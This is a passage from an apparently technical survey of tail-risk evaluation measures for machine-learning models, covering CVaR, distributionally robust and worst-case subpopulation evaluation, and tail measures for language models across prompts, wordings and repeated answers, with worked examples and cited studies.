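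The problem extends beyond CVaR. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) consider a large family of worst-case measures, each based on the reweighting of the data that raises a model's average loss most, within a limit on how far the weights may depart from the original distribution. They prove that when items are scored right or wrong, these measures rank models in the same order as ordinary error, except for ties between models whose worst-case error has reached 1. This is because, much as with CVaR, the most damaging reweighting can only move weight from correct items to wrong ones, and the amount it can move depends only on the error rate.

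Classifiers train on smoother losses such as cross-entropy, which the theorem does not cover. For these, Hu and colleagues prove a weaker result for models with a single numerical output, including binary classifiers. Any solution that worst-case training reaches is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises badly wrong predictions more. They conclude that in classification the steeper loss does more harm than good, because it makes the model sensitive to outliers. In regression, where people judge the model by the same loss it trained on, worst-case training can protect against a changed mix of cases, but it also makes the model sensitive to outliers.

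Choosing a model at random for each query can avoid the collapse without changing the scoring. Zhai and colleagues give an example with five models, each 90% accurate, where at least four are right on every item. Each model alone has a CVaR of 1 at α = 10%. If the system picks one of the five at random for each query, no item has more than a 20% chance of error, so CVaR drops to 0.2 while average accuracy stays at 90%. This works because each item's loss becomes a probability of error instead of 0 or 1. Whether users are better off is debatable, since each answer is still either right or wrong, but the risk no longer falls on the same people every time.

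The same applies to a system whose answers already vary from run to run. One of the two agents in the first section solved the same half of its tasks on every run, while the other solved every task half of the time. If each task's loss is its failure rate over many runs, CVaR at α = 10% is 1 for the first agent and 0.5 for the second.

CVaR therefore needs either graded losses or losses averaged within groups. If each item in the running example is given its group's error rate as its loss, the worst 5% of items are group C and part of group B. The original model then has a CVaR of (2 × 50 + 3 × 15) / 5 = 29%, against 45% for the second model, so CVaR now sensibly ranks the original model as better.

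### The choice of scale

With graded losses, the ranking of models can depend on the scale used to measure the loss. Suppose two models each predict the prices of ten houses. The first has errors of $90,000 and $10,000 on two of them, the second has errors of $60,000 on two, and both get the rest right. At α = 20%, the CVaR of the absolute error is $50,000 for the first model and $60,000 for the second. Squaring the errors reverses the order, since the CVaR is then 41 for the first model and 36 for the second, in units of ($10,000)².

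The mean also reverses in this example, but the quantile never does, because squaring positive errors preserves their order. This is an advantage when the scores are only good for ranking, as may be true of a five-point quality rating. CVaR treats the step from 1 to 2 as being as bad as the step from 4 to 5, though nobody knows whether it is.

Loss scales without an upper limit need particular care. Under cross-entropy, a model that gives the true answer a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6, and one that gives it 0.01% has a loss of 9.2. Under the squared difference between that probability and 1, the losses are 0.98 and nearly 1.00. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate the tail under cross-entropy but have little effect on it under the squared difference. The evaluator should fix the scale before looking at any results and, if possible, base it on the consequences of errors.

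### Mislabelled items in the tail

A good model has high losses on mislabeled items because it disagrees with their labels. Suppose 2% of the labels in a two-class test set are wrong. One model gives the true class a probability of 99% on every item, and a weaker model gives it 90%. Both are scored by cross-entropy against the recorded labels.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on a correctly labelled item | 0.01 | 0.11 |
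| Loss on a mislabelled item | 4.61 | 2.30 |
| Mean loss | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| CVaR at α = 5% | 1.85 | 0.98 |

The stronger model has a lower loss on every correctly labelled item and a lower mean loss overall, but its CVaR is almost twice as high. Mislabelled items make up 2% of the data and 40% of the worst 5% of losses. At α = 2%, they would make up the whole tail, and CVaR would measure only how confidently each model's predictions differ from the wrong labels.

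The best evidence of the damage comes from training. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict reoffending from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. Training on CVaR gave lower and much less stable accuracy than ERM, both on average and for the worst group. The researchers then repeatedly removed the 200 training items with the highest loss and retrained, until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049. On the remaining items, CVaR training was stable and did well. When they randomly flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM got only slightly worse, but CVaR training got much worse. The label-flipping test is more convincing because removing high-loss items probably also discards some that are hard but correct, as the researchers acknowledge.

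Their remedy, DORO, sets aside the share ε of items with the highest losses at each training step and computes CVaR on the rest. In the ten-loss example, ε = 10% removes the 8. The worst 20% of the remaining nine items is 1.8 items, so the trimmed CVaR is (5 + 0.8 × 3) / 1.8 = 4.1, compared with 6.5 before. The trimmed figure is better if the 8 came from a wrong label, but if the 8 was the one translation that reversed a medical instruction, trimming has removed the most important case. An evaluator can't distinguish these two situations from the losses alone.

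Trimming did help in the experiments. The table gives the accuracy on the worst of several overlapping groups, in per cent.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR training | CVaR training with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

The CelebA figures also show that tail training can be useful despite the theorem of Hu and colleagues. Worst-group accuracy is a different measure from the CVaR of right-or-wrong losses, and CVaR training raised it by more than 12 points, although average accuracy fell from 95.0% to 82.8%. The researchers also needed group labels to pick the best settings and stopping point. Selecting models by the lowest CVaR or trimmed CVaR instead gave unsatisfactory results.

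The share to trim, ε, is hard to set. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose and then fell as ε increased, peaking at 0.5%. The smallest group made up about 0.8% of the data, so an ε of 1% could remove all of it. The theoretical guarantee weakens for the same reason. With ε = 1% and a group that makes up 5% of the data, the bound on that group's loss is at best about six times the root-mean-square loss. Simple algebra gives a tighter limit of 4.5 times for any model, with or without trimming.

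*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's algorithm has no proof of convergence. DORO's rule for discarding items can fail even on the basic problem of estimating a mean from contaminated data, because bad data may not have the highest losses, particularly if the model has already adapted to them.

A less drastic option for a test set is to check the labels in the tail by hand. At α = 5%, the tail of a 1,000-item test set contains only 50 items. When comparing two models, the evaluator should check the worst items of both, because correcting only the labels in one model's tail would favour that model.

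### Comparing models without choosing α

Any single CVaR depends on α, and two evaluators may reasonably choose different values. Stochastic dominance avoids the choice by requiring one model to do at least as well at every α. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, use two forms of it to rank language models. Restated for losses instead of scores, they are:

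- First-order dominance: the model's quantile is no higher than the other model's at any α.
- Second-order dominance: the model's CVaR is no higher than the other model's at any α.

Anyone who prefers smaller losses should prefer a model that has first-order dominance over another. Second-order dominance is easier to achieve, but it justifies that preference only for people who are also averse to risk. Because every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs, a model that dominates in the second order does at least as well on every spectral measure, including the mean.

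Models A and B from the earlier comparison show the difference. A's quantile is better than B's at α = 5% and worse at α = 3%, so neither model dominates in the first order. A's CVaR is 4/α, capped at 100, and is never below B's, which is always 4. B therefore dominates in the second order, and no risk-averse evaluator has a reason to choose A.

Measures of spread can contradict dominance. Suppose a model has a loss of 10 on every item, and a new version reduces the loss to 0 on a tenth of them. The new version is no worse on any item, so it dominates the original in both orders. Yet the mean plus standard deviation rises from 10 to 9 + 3 = 12. Nitsure and colleagues list the standard deviation as inconsistent with second-order dominance and CVaR as consistent with it.

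Under right-or-wrong scoring, the model with fewer errors always dominates in both orders, so dominance reduces to accuracy just as CVaR does. With graded losses, often neither model dominates. For example, the ten-loss model has a lower CVaR than a model with a loss of 3 on every item when α is above two thirds, and a higher CVaR when α is below two thirds. An evaluator can report this crossing point and let readers decide whether the α they care about is above or below it.

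Nitsure and colleagues instead measure how far one model is from dominating another. They integrate each model's sorted outcomes from the worst end to get a curve, then square the difference between the two curves. Their ratio is the share of the total area under this squared difference that comes from regions where the first model's curve is worse. It is 0 if the first model fully dominates the second and 1 if the second fully dominates the first. To rank many models, they average each model's ratios against all the others.

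In the example, the ratio is 0.61 for the claim that the ten-loss model dominates and 0.39 for the claim that the steady model does. The steady model would therefore rank first, although its mean loss is 3 and the other's is 2. That may well be the right ranking for a cautious buyer. But the squared area also weights different parts of the tail, so the evaluator is still choosing how to weight them, only less explicitly than when setting α. With few test items, the comparison at small α is also unreliable because it rests on only a handful of losses.

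## Worst-case performance over all subpopulations of a given size

To measure worst-case subpopulation performance, the evaluator chooses attributes, such as age and region, and a minimum share of the data, then looks for the subpopulation defined by those attributes, and at least that large, on which the model performs worst. This is a middle ground between worst-group accuracy, which needs a list of groups, and the CVaR of single items, which can group unrelated errors together.

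This is a form of distributionally robust evaluation. The evaluator keeps the model fixed, chooses a set of populations that the model might plausibly face, and finds the highest expected loss in the set:

worst-case loss = max over populations Q in the set of (expected loss under Q)

Training methods such as group DRO minimise a quantity of this kind. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* presents a training procedure that covers all subpopulations of a given size. It gives good results on unseen subpopulations in tasks such as predicting wine quality and reoffending, but it needs a lot of computation. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2021) point out in *Evaluating model performance under worst-case subpopulations* that each step involves n² variables for n training items, or 100 million for 10,000 items. They only evaluate models that are already trained, which lets them test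 large neural networks.

### Which populations to include

In the 1,000-item example, groups A, B and C make up 90%, 8% and 2% of the data, and the model's error rates on them are 3%, 15% and 50%. The worst-case error rate depends heavily on which other mixes of the groups the evaluator allows.

| Set of populations | Worst mix of A, B and C | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The test mix only | 90%, 8%, 2% | 4.9% |
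| Divergence ball of radius 0.1 | 79%, 11%, 10% | 9.2% |
| Subpopulations of share at least 10% | 0%, 80%, 20% | 22% |
| All mixtures of the groups | 0%, 0%, 100% | 50% |

The set of all group mixtures is too narrow in one respect, because it keeps the distribution of cases within each group fixed. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the smallest group of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell notably for most existing training methods.

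A subpopulation of share at least α is any part of the data containing at least a fraction α of it. Any kind of case is at most 1/α times as common in such a subpopulation as in the full data. At α = 10%, group C, which makes up 2% of the data, can make up at most 20% of a subpopulation.

A divergence ball contains every population within a chosen statistical distance of the data. The table uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of q log(q/p) over the groups, where p is a group's share of the data and q is its share of the new population. Even a radius of 0.1 lets group C become five times as common. Few evaluators could say whether 0.1 is the right radius, whereas a minimum share of 10% is easy to understand. Li and colleagues also find that the shifts in such sets are often contrived and hard to interpret.

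These sets only reweight cases that already occur in the data. Wasserstein balls, which are based on how far data points would have to move, can also include new cases. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares training on such a ball with a method that needs no radius. That method limits how fast the expected loss can rise above a set baseline as a population moves away from the data. The paper calls this rate the fragility measure.

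Adding populations to a set can raise its worst case but never lower it, and a wide set soon includes populations that would never occur. Hu and colleagues give this as one of two reasons why divergence balls are too pessimistic for classification. The other is that predictions are scored only as right or wrong. In the example, the worst error rate in a ball of radius 0.1 is 17% when single items can be reweighted, because all the extra weight can go to errors, and 9.2% when only whole groups can be. Hu and colleagues therefore assume some structure in how the data can change.

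An evaluator can also calibrate the set against a real change. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds a language model's worst-case performance when unrecorded variables differ between two populations. If the evaluator has some labels from the new population, they can adjust the set until its worst case matches the performance they observe there.

### Coherent risk measures are worst cases

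A standard theorem connects such sets to the four properties that make a risk measure coherent. On a finite test set, a measure is coherent if and only if it is the worst expected loss over some set of reweightings of the items:

risk = max over weights q in the set of (q₁ℓ₁ + … + qₙℓₙ)

Here ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the losses, and the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. For general distributions, the theorem requires technical conditions.

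A worst case of this form is coherent. With fixed weights, raising an item's loss cannot lower the weighted mean, doubling every loss doubles the mean, and adding a constant to every loss adds that constant to the mean. Taking the maximum over the set of weights preserves these properties. The worst case is also subadditive, because under the weights that are worst for the sum of two losses, the mean of the sum is the sum of the two means, and neither mean can exceed the worst case for its own loss.

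The mean is the worst-case weighted average loss over a set that contains only equal weights. For CVaR, the set contains all weightings in which no weight exceeds 1/(αn), and for worst-group loss it contains all mixtures of the groups. The quantile is not subadditive, so it is not the worst case over any set of weightings.

Choosing a coherent measure therefore also means choosing a set of populations to guard against, and evaluators can ask whether those populations are plausible. For the CVaR of single items, the set includes a population made up only of the model's worst items.

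### From conditional risk to the worst subpopulation

Li and colleagues write Z for the chosen attributes, which can be numerical or categorical, and μ(Z) for the conditional risk, the expected loss given those attributes. The worst subpopulation of share α consists of the items whose attributes have the highest conditional risk, so its expected loss is the CVaR of μ(Z). This is the same calculation as for single items, with each item's loss replaced by the expected loss for its attributes.

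Suppose Z is the group in the 1,000-item example and α = 10%. The worst 100 items are the 20 in group C and the 80 in group B. Their expected number of errors is 10 + 12 = 22, so the worst-case error rate is 22%. The CVaR of single items is 49%, because all 49 errors fit into the worst 100 items.

| Minimum share α | Worst subpopulation defined by group | CVaR of single items |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
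| 50% | 6.8% | 9.8% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 24.5% |
| 10% | 22% | 49% |
| 5% | 29% | 98% |
| 2% | 50% | 100% |

The difference of 27 points at α = 10% comes from the 27 errors in group A. Membership in A predicts only a 3% error rate, not which items the model will get wrong, but the CVaR of single items selects the errors anyway. No deployment could include those 27 items without the other 873 in group A, unless some unrecorded attribute set them apart.

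### The threshold share α*

Evaluators who find it hard to choose α can instead set the highest loss they would accept. Li and colleagues define α* as the smallest share at which worst-case subpopulation performance is still acceptable. A low α* is good because it means that only small subpopulations can have an unacceptable loss.

Suppose the limit in the example is a 10% error rate. For α of at least 10%, the worst-case error rate is 3% + 1.9%/α, which reaches the limit at α = 27%. No subpopulation defined by group exceeds the limit if it is larger than 27% of the data. The second model from the first section, with accuracies of 98%, 85% and 10%, has an α* of 35%, so it is less robust by this standard, although its average accuracy is slightly higher.

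Li and colleagues suggest that evaluators who prefer to fix α set it to the size of a group that matters. In their data on patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over makes up 5% of the total. Setting α = 5% then covers every group of at least that size that the attributes can define, including groups no one has thought of.

### Estimating the worst case

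The evaluator can observe the loss on each item but not the conditional risk. With three groups, the average loss in each group estimates that risk well enough. With many attributes, most combinations occur once or never, so Li and colleagues fit a second model to predict the first model's loss. Their 2021 procedure has steps 1, 2 and 4 below, and a later version of the paper adds the correction in step 3.

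1. Split the test data into two parts. On the first part, fit a model that predicts the loss from Z.
2. Use it to predict the loss of each item in the second part, and compute the CVaR of the predictions.
3. Take the items with the highest predicted losses, up to a share α. Subtract their mean predicted loss from their mean actual loss, and add the difference to the estimate.
4. Swap the two parts, repeat and average the results.

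Suppose the second part has 1,000 items and α = 10%. If the predicted error rate on the worst 100 items is 18%, but the evaluated model gets 22 of them wrong, the correction adds four percentage points and the estimate becomes 22%. The corrected estimate is essentially the observed error rate on the items the loss predictor picked out.

The data must be split because a flexible loss predictor applied to the same items it was fitted on could memorise each item's loss, and the result would then approach the CVaR of the individual items' losses.

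Small mistakes by the loss predictor matter little after the correction. Most items it wrongly includes have nearly the same conditional risk as those it wrongly leaves out, because both are close to the cutoff. Li and colleagues prove that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n even if the loss predictor improves more slowly, provided it improves at some minimum rate and other conditions hold. Large mistakes are more serious. If the predictor misses the worst subpopulation altogether, the estimate describes a milder one and is too low, and the output gives no sign of the error.

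### Warfarin doses and satellite images

The right dose of warfarin can differ between patients by a factor of ten. Li and colleagues used records of 4,788 patients to compare four kinds of model, including linear regression and random forests. Earlier work had found that linear regression predicted doses as well on average as more complicated models. To test whether this was also true for the worst-performing subpopulations, the researchers let Z include every recorded feature, from age and race to genetic markers.

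Linear regression's loss stayed close to that of the other models down to α = 5%, which supports using the simplest model. But all four did badly in the tail, with losses up to six times the average. The loss was the squared error in the square root of the dose, so a sixfold loss means a typical error about 2.4 times as large on that scale. Some of the tail loss may be unavoidable, since some patients' doses may be hard for any model to predict.

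The second study tested whether the measure could predict failures on future data. Four models classified satellite images into 62 categories of building or land use, with accuracies of 59% to 61% on images taken up to 2013. One was built on CLIP, which matches images with text. The other three were pretrained on ImageNet, a much smaller dataset than CLIP's. Two of these were DenseNets, and one of them used invariant training, which penalises features that relate differently to the label in different domains.

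Li and colleagues estimated worst-case performance on the older images, where Z included location, year and cloud cover. The CLIP-based model did substantially better than the others, and its lead grew as α fell. They then scored all four models on images from 2016 to 2018. The losses in the table are cross-entropy.

| Model | Accuracy to 2013 | Loss to 2013 | Accuracy 2016–18 | Loss 2016–18 | Accuracy, Africa 2016–18 | Loss, Africa 2016–18 |
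|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, standard training | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, invariant training | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% | 5.61 |

A developer who chose a model by average loss on the older images would have picked the DenseNet with invariant training, which later had the lowest overall accuracy. Using the worst-case estimate instead, they would have picked the CLIP-based model, which did best on every later measure.

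This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers included the CLIP-based model because earlier work had already found such models to be robust, so the test is a single success at identifying a model with a known advantage. The models also differ more in loss than in accuracy. On African images, the standard DenseNet is five points less accurate than the CLIP-based model, but its loss is 76% higher. Since cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes, the tail estimate may reflect overconfidence as much as a higher error rate.

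### Choosing the attributes

If Z contains no attributes, every item has the same conditional risk and the worst case equals the average loss. If Z identifies every item, including its label, each item's conditional risk is its own loss and the worst case is the CVaR of the individual losses. The table shows cases in between, using the earlier split of group B into 70 items recorded by day, with 4 errors, and 10 recorded at night, with 8 errors.

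| Attributes in Z | Worst case at α = 10% | Worst case at α = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Group | 22% | 38% |
| Group, with B split by time of day | 22% | 60% |
| Every detail of the item and its label | 49% | 100% |

As with finer lists of groups, adding an attribute can raise the true worst case but never lower it. Splitting by time of day makes no difference at α = 10%, because the worst subpopulation contains all of group B with or without the split.

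Including the label in Z requires particular care. In the satellite study, doing so considerably worsened worst-case performance for all the models, because some categories are much harder than others. That result is useful if the mix of categories may change, but otherwise it mainly shows that some kinds of building are hard to recognise.

Leaving out an important attribute has the opposite effect. On the same images, a DenseNet's accuracy looked similar across regions and across years but varied substantially between combinations of region and year. If Z had contained only the region, the estimate would have missed most of that variation.

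With a rich Z, the estimate also depends on how well the loss predictor works. Two evaluators using the same attributes and data could get different results because one predictor captured a pattern that the other didn't. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even a correct estimate may be too conservative when the attributes have a natural geometry. For example, the worst 5% of locations may be scattered around the world, whereas real deployments tend to cover connected regions.

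### Holding some attributes fixed

The worst subpopulation may differ from the full dataset in ways the evaluator considers irrelevant. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) gives the example of a hospital that wants to know how a model would perform if doctors ordered laboratory tests differently. If every attribute can shift, the worst subpopulation may just have patients of different ages. The paper's method lets the evaluator name some variables whose distribution must stay the same and others whose distribution may change.

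If the group shares in the running example stay fixed but the time of day may change, the worst subpopulation at α = 10% consists of the worst tenth of each group. For group B, that is eight night-time items with an expected error rate of 80%. If time of day does not affect the error rates of groups A and C, the worst-case error rate is 0.9 × 3 + 0.08 × 80 + 0.02 × 50 = 10.1%, compared with 22% when the group shares can change too.

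The researchers applied this method to a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They trained the model on one hospital's emergency department records and evaluated it on 10,000 held-out patients. They kept demographics and disease status fixed and let test ordering vary. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at this hospital and 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. The worst subpopulation with a 23% ordering rate made up 39% of the first hospital's data. The model's estimated accuracy on this subpopulation was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital.

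A worst case is a lower bound on accuracy, so the theory doesn't guarantee such close agreement, which may be partly luck. Accuracy is also a weak measure here because only 2.1% of the patients in the full dataset had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be right about 98% of the time. The method also can't assess situations that are missing from the data. For example, the researchers note that emergency department records can't show how a model would do in intensive care.

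Li and colleagues dispute Subbaswamy and colleagues' central theorem, which guarantees that the estimate converges at the 1/√n rate and supports valid confidence intervals. Both methods use a cutoff to separate the tail from the rest. Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate the cutoff on one part of the data and use it on another, while Li and colleagues recompute it on the part where they calculate CVaR. Li and colleagues argue that Subbaswamy and colleagues' approach needs a separate correction for errors in the cutoff, that the proof that it includes this correction is wrong, and that the estimator does not appear to be debiased. Both groups draw on *Robust causal inference under covariate shift via worst-case subpopulation treatment effects* (Jeong and Namkoong, 2020), which developed a debiased estimator for a similar problem about treatment effects.

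A simple case suggests that the objection may matter more for the proof than for the estimator. If conditional risk is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true cutoff at α = 10% is 0.90 and the true worst case is 0.95. The formula used by Subbaswamy and colleagues gives 0.88 + (0.12² / 2) / 0.1 = 0.952 with a cutoff of 0.88, and 0.9505 with a cutoff of 0.89. Halving the error in the cutoff cuts the error in the result to a quarter, as it should for a debiased estimator. This doesn't repair the proof, and the case assumes that the conditional risk is known exactly.

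### Describing the worst subpopulation

A developer can't tell from a worst-case figure alone which patients are at risk. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), some of them from the US Food and Drug Administration, add a step that turns the worst subset into named groups. They used 60,998 hospital stays and 91 attributes, most of them other illnesses, to test a model that predicts whether patients will deteriorate.

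The model's AUC was 0.986 on all patients and 0.919 on the worst 5%. The researchers set the minimum acceptable AUC at 0.944, the score of a baseline model, and the model fell below it once the subset shrank to about 10% of patients. That share is a practical counterpart of α* rather than α* itself, because AUC is not an average of per-item losses. The algorithm chose each subset for its high expected loss, so another subset of the same size might have a lower AUC.

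They then fitted simple rules, each with at most three attributes, to the worst 10% and kept 13 groups whose AUC was significantly below the threshold. The group with the lowest AUC, 0.81, consisted of 562 patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. An exhaustive search of 34,716 groups defined by one or two attributes found 748 weak groups, including all 13, but many of the 748 overlapped.

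The researchers also retrained the model with more patients from the group with anaemia and lung disease. This raised the AUC for that group and for the whole hospital population, so at least part of the weakness came from a shortage of training data.

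## Tail measures for language models

A language model's scores vary because some prompts are harder than others, the same request can be worded in many ways, and the model can give different answers to identical text. Each source of variation produces its own distribution of scores, with its own tail. The three hypothetical models below each answer two prompts twice in each of two wordings. Wording 1 is clean text, and wording 2 contains typing errors.

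| Model | Prompt 1, wording 1 | Prompt 1, wording 2 | Prompt 2, wording 1 | Prompt 2, wording 2 | Mean | Worst prompt | Worst wording | Worse of two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90, 90 | 90, 90 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 70 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| W | 90, 90 | 50, 50 | 90, 90 | 50, 50 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| R | 90, 50 | 90, 50 | 90, 50 | 90, 50 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 50 |

Models P, W and R all average 70. P fails for anyone who asks the second question, W fails for people who type carelessly, and R fails for everyone half of the time. A benchmark with only clean text would give W a score of 90, and a benchmark with a single answer per prompt could not distinguish R's chance failures from failures caused by a hard prompt.

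### The tail over prompts

Leaderboards often rank models by mean win rate, roughly the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. Narrow wins count as much as large ones. Suppose one model scores 80 on nine prompts and 0 on a tenth, while another scores 70 on all ten. The first model wins nine of the ten comparisons, but it scores 0 on its worst tenth of prompts, compared with 70 for the second model.

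Nitsure and colleagues ranked 12 open models from 2022 and 2023 by combining eight automatic measures of how well each model followed instructions on 5,000 test examples. Flan-T5, a Google model, came sixth by mean win rate but last by second-order dominance, which compares CVaR at every tail fraction. It came 11th when they used ChatGPT's judgements instead of the automatic measures.

The tail explains only part of that fall. First-order dominance compares quantiles and gives the worst outputs no extra weight, yet it already ranked Flan-T5 11th. Counting the size of wins and losses seems to have mattered more than emphasising the worst outputs. In a second test, on toxic text from five models, both kinds of dominance ranked the models in the same order once the researchers pooled toxic and harmless prompts.

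*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) compared newer models and found even less reordering. It tested 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language-model judges scored each answer from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. The harm score H is one minus the product of (1 − score) over the four scores, and the loss is −log(1 − H). The main measure is CVaR at α = 5%, the mean loss on the roughly 45 prompts with the highest losses. The table shows seven of the models.

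| Model | Mean loss | Rank by mean | CVaR at α = 5% | Rank by CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1 | 1.69 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 2 | 3.78 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3 | 3.50 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 4 | 3.87 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 6 | 4.52 | 6 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 8 | 5.73 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 11 | 8.40 | 11 |

Ranking the 11 models by mean loss and by CVaR gives the same order except that second and third place swap, and the 95% intervals for those two models' CVaRs overlap. The results include no pair of models with similar averages and a more than twofold difference in the tail, although the abstract mentions such differences. The two models in the paper's example of a reversed decision rank seventh and eighth on both measures, so the example does not show a reversal.

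The tail figures are more useful for showing how harm is distributed across prompts. The worst 5% of prompts account for more than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total loss but less than a fifth of Llama 3.1 405B's. A developer could therefore remove much of Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured harm by fixing its responses to a few dozen prompts, but the same approach would not work for Llama 3.1 405B.

These results depend on the logarithmic scale, which spreads the models out. On the original scale from 0 to 1, ten of the 11 models have CVaRs between 0.96 and 1.00. The results also depend on the judges, two of which were among the models tested, although leaving out any one judge changed the models' order little. A model can lower its loss by refusing to answer. Each model answered each prompt only once, so its worst 45 results reflect both difficult prompts and unlucky answers.

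### The tail over wordings

Some early studies found large performance gaps between prompt wordings. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a study that changed only details such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found gaps of up to 76 percentage points. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a gap of 45 points between the best and worst wordings for Llama-2-70B-chat, whose worst score was 9.4%. In the same family, the 70-billion-parameter model had a higher mean score than the 7-billion one, but also a slightly higher standard deviation across wordings.

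Worst-wording figures are comparable only if evaluators define "worst wording" in the same way. One definition is the lowest score that any single template gets on the whole benchmark. Another is the average of the model's scores on each question's worst wording. Suppose a model answers ten questions in ten wordings and gets one question wrong in each wording, a different one each time. Every template scores 90%, with no gap between templates, but the average over each question's worst wording is 0%.

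The scoring method also affects how much accuracy varies between prompt templates. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates in *Flaw or Artifact?*. For multiple-choice questions, the usual automatic method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed options. Under this method, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small open model, on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model read the full answers and judged whether they were right, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The average correlation between different templates' rankings of four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

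Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. This is convincing for template averages but less so for single questions. Human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 73% of questions overall but only 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The models always output their most probable next word, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes. For roughly a quarter of questions, a user's wording could determine whether the answer was right, even though these changes largely cancelled out in the average.

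In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models still had the problem by altering questions in well-known benchmarks in ways that should not change the correct answer. Checks by people and a language model found that almost all the altered questions kept the necessary information. For each kind of change, the table gives the drop in accuracy from the original text to the worst variant, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

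| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Most models handle paraphrases well, which fits the findings of Hua and colleagues. Typing errors still lower every model's score by several points. A single kind of change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases. Much stronger models have since succeeded both commercial ones, and GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning, so the table does not show how well the best systems of late 2026 perform.

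The study also divides the variance in right-or-wrong results into a part due to the questions and a part due to their wording. If a model always gets one question right and gets a second right in half of its wordings, its overall accuracy is 75% and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The variance within questions is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second, or 0.125 on average, so wording accounts for two thirds of the total. For real models, Romanou and colleagues found shares of up to about half. They ran each variant once, so this share includes any randomness in a model's answers, and they treat it as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

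Picking out the best or worst wording adds another error. If 12 wordings all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the evaluator tests each on its own set of 100 questions, the best and worst results will differ by about 13 points on average through chance alone. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt often changed between evaluation conditions, especially when the evaluation budget was small. As with groups, the worst score tends to fall as evaluators add wordings. A low quantile, such as the score that 90% of wordings reach, does not have this tendency, but it still describes only the wordings that the evaluator chose.

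### The tail over repeated answers

Two well-known benchmarks include a score for reliability over repeated attempts. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, has a worst-of-k score, which takes the lowest-scoring of a model's k answers to each conversation and averages these scores over conversations. τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents from Sierra, measures how often all k attempts at a task succeed, which is the pass^k of the first section. If every attempt is scored 0 or 1, the two measures are identical, because the lowest of k scores is 1 only when all of them are 1.

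For a model that succeeds 90% of the time, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed depends on how the failures are spread across tasks, as with the two agents in the first section. If every attempt at every task has an independent 10% chance of failure, all k succeed with probability 0.9^k. If failures are fully correlated, the model always fails on the same tenth of tasks and always succeeds on the rest. The middle column describes a model that always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the others.

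| Attempts k | Independent failures | Half of tasks reliable | Fully correlated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 82% | 90% |
| 4 | 66% | 70% | 90% |
| 8 | 43% | 58% | 90% |
| 16 | 19% | 51% | 90% |

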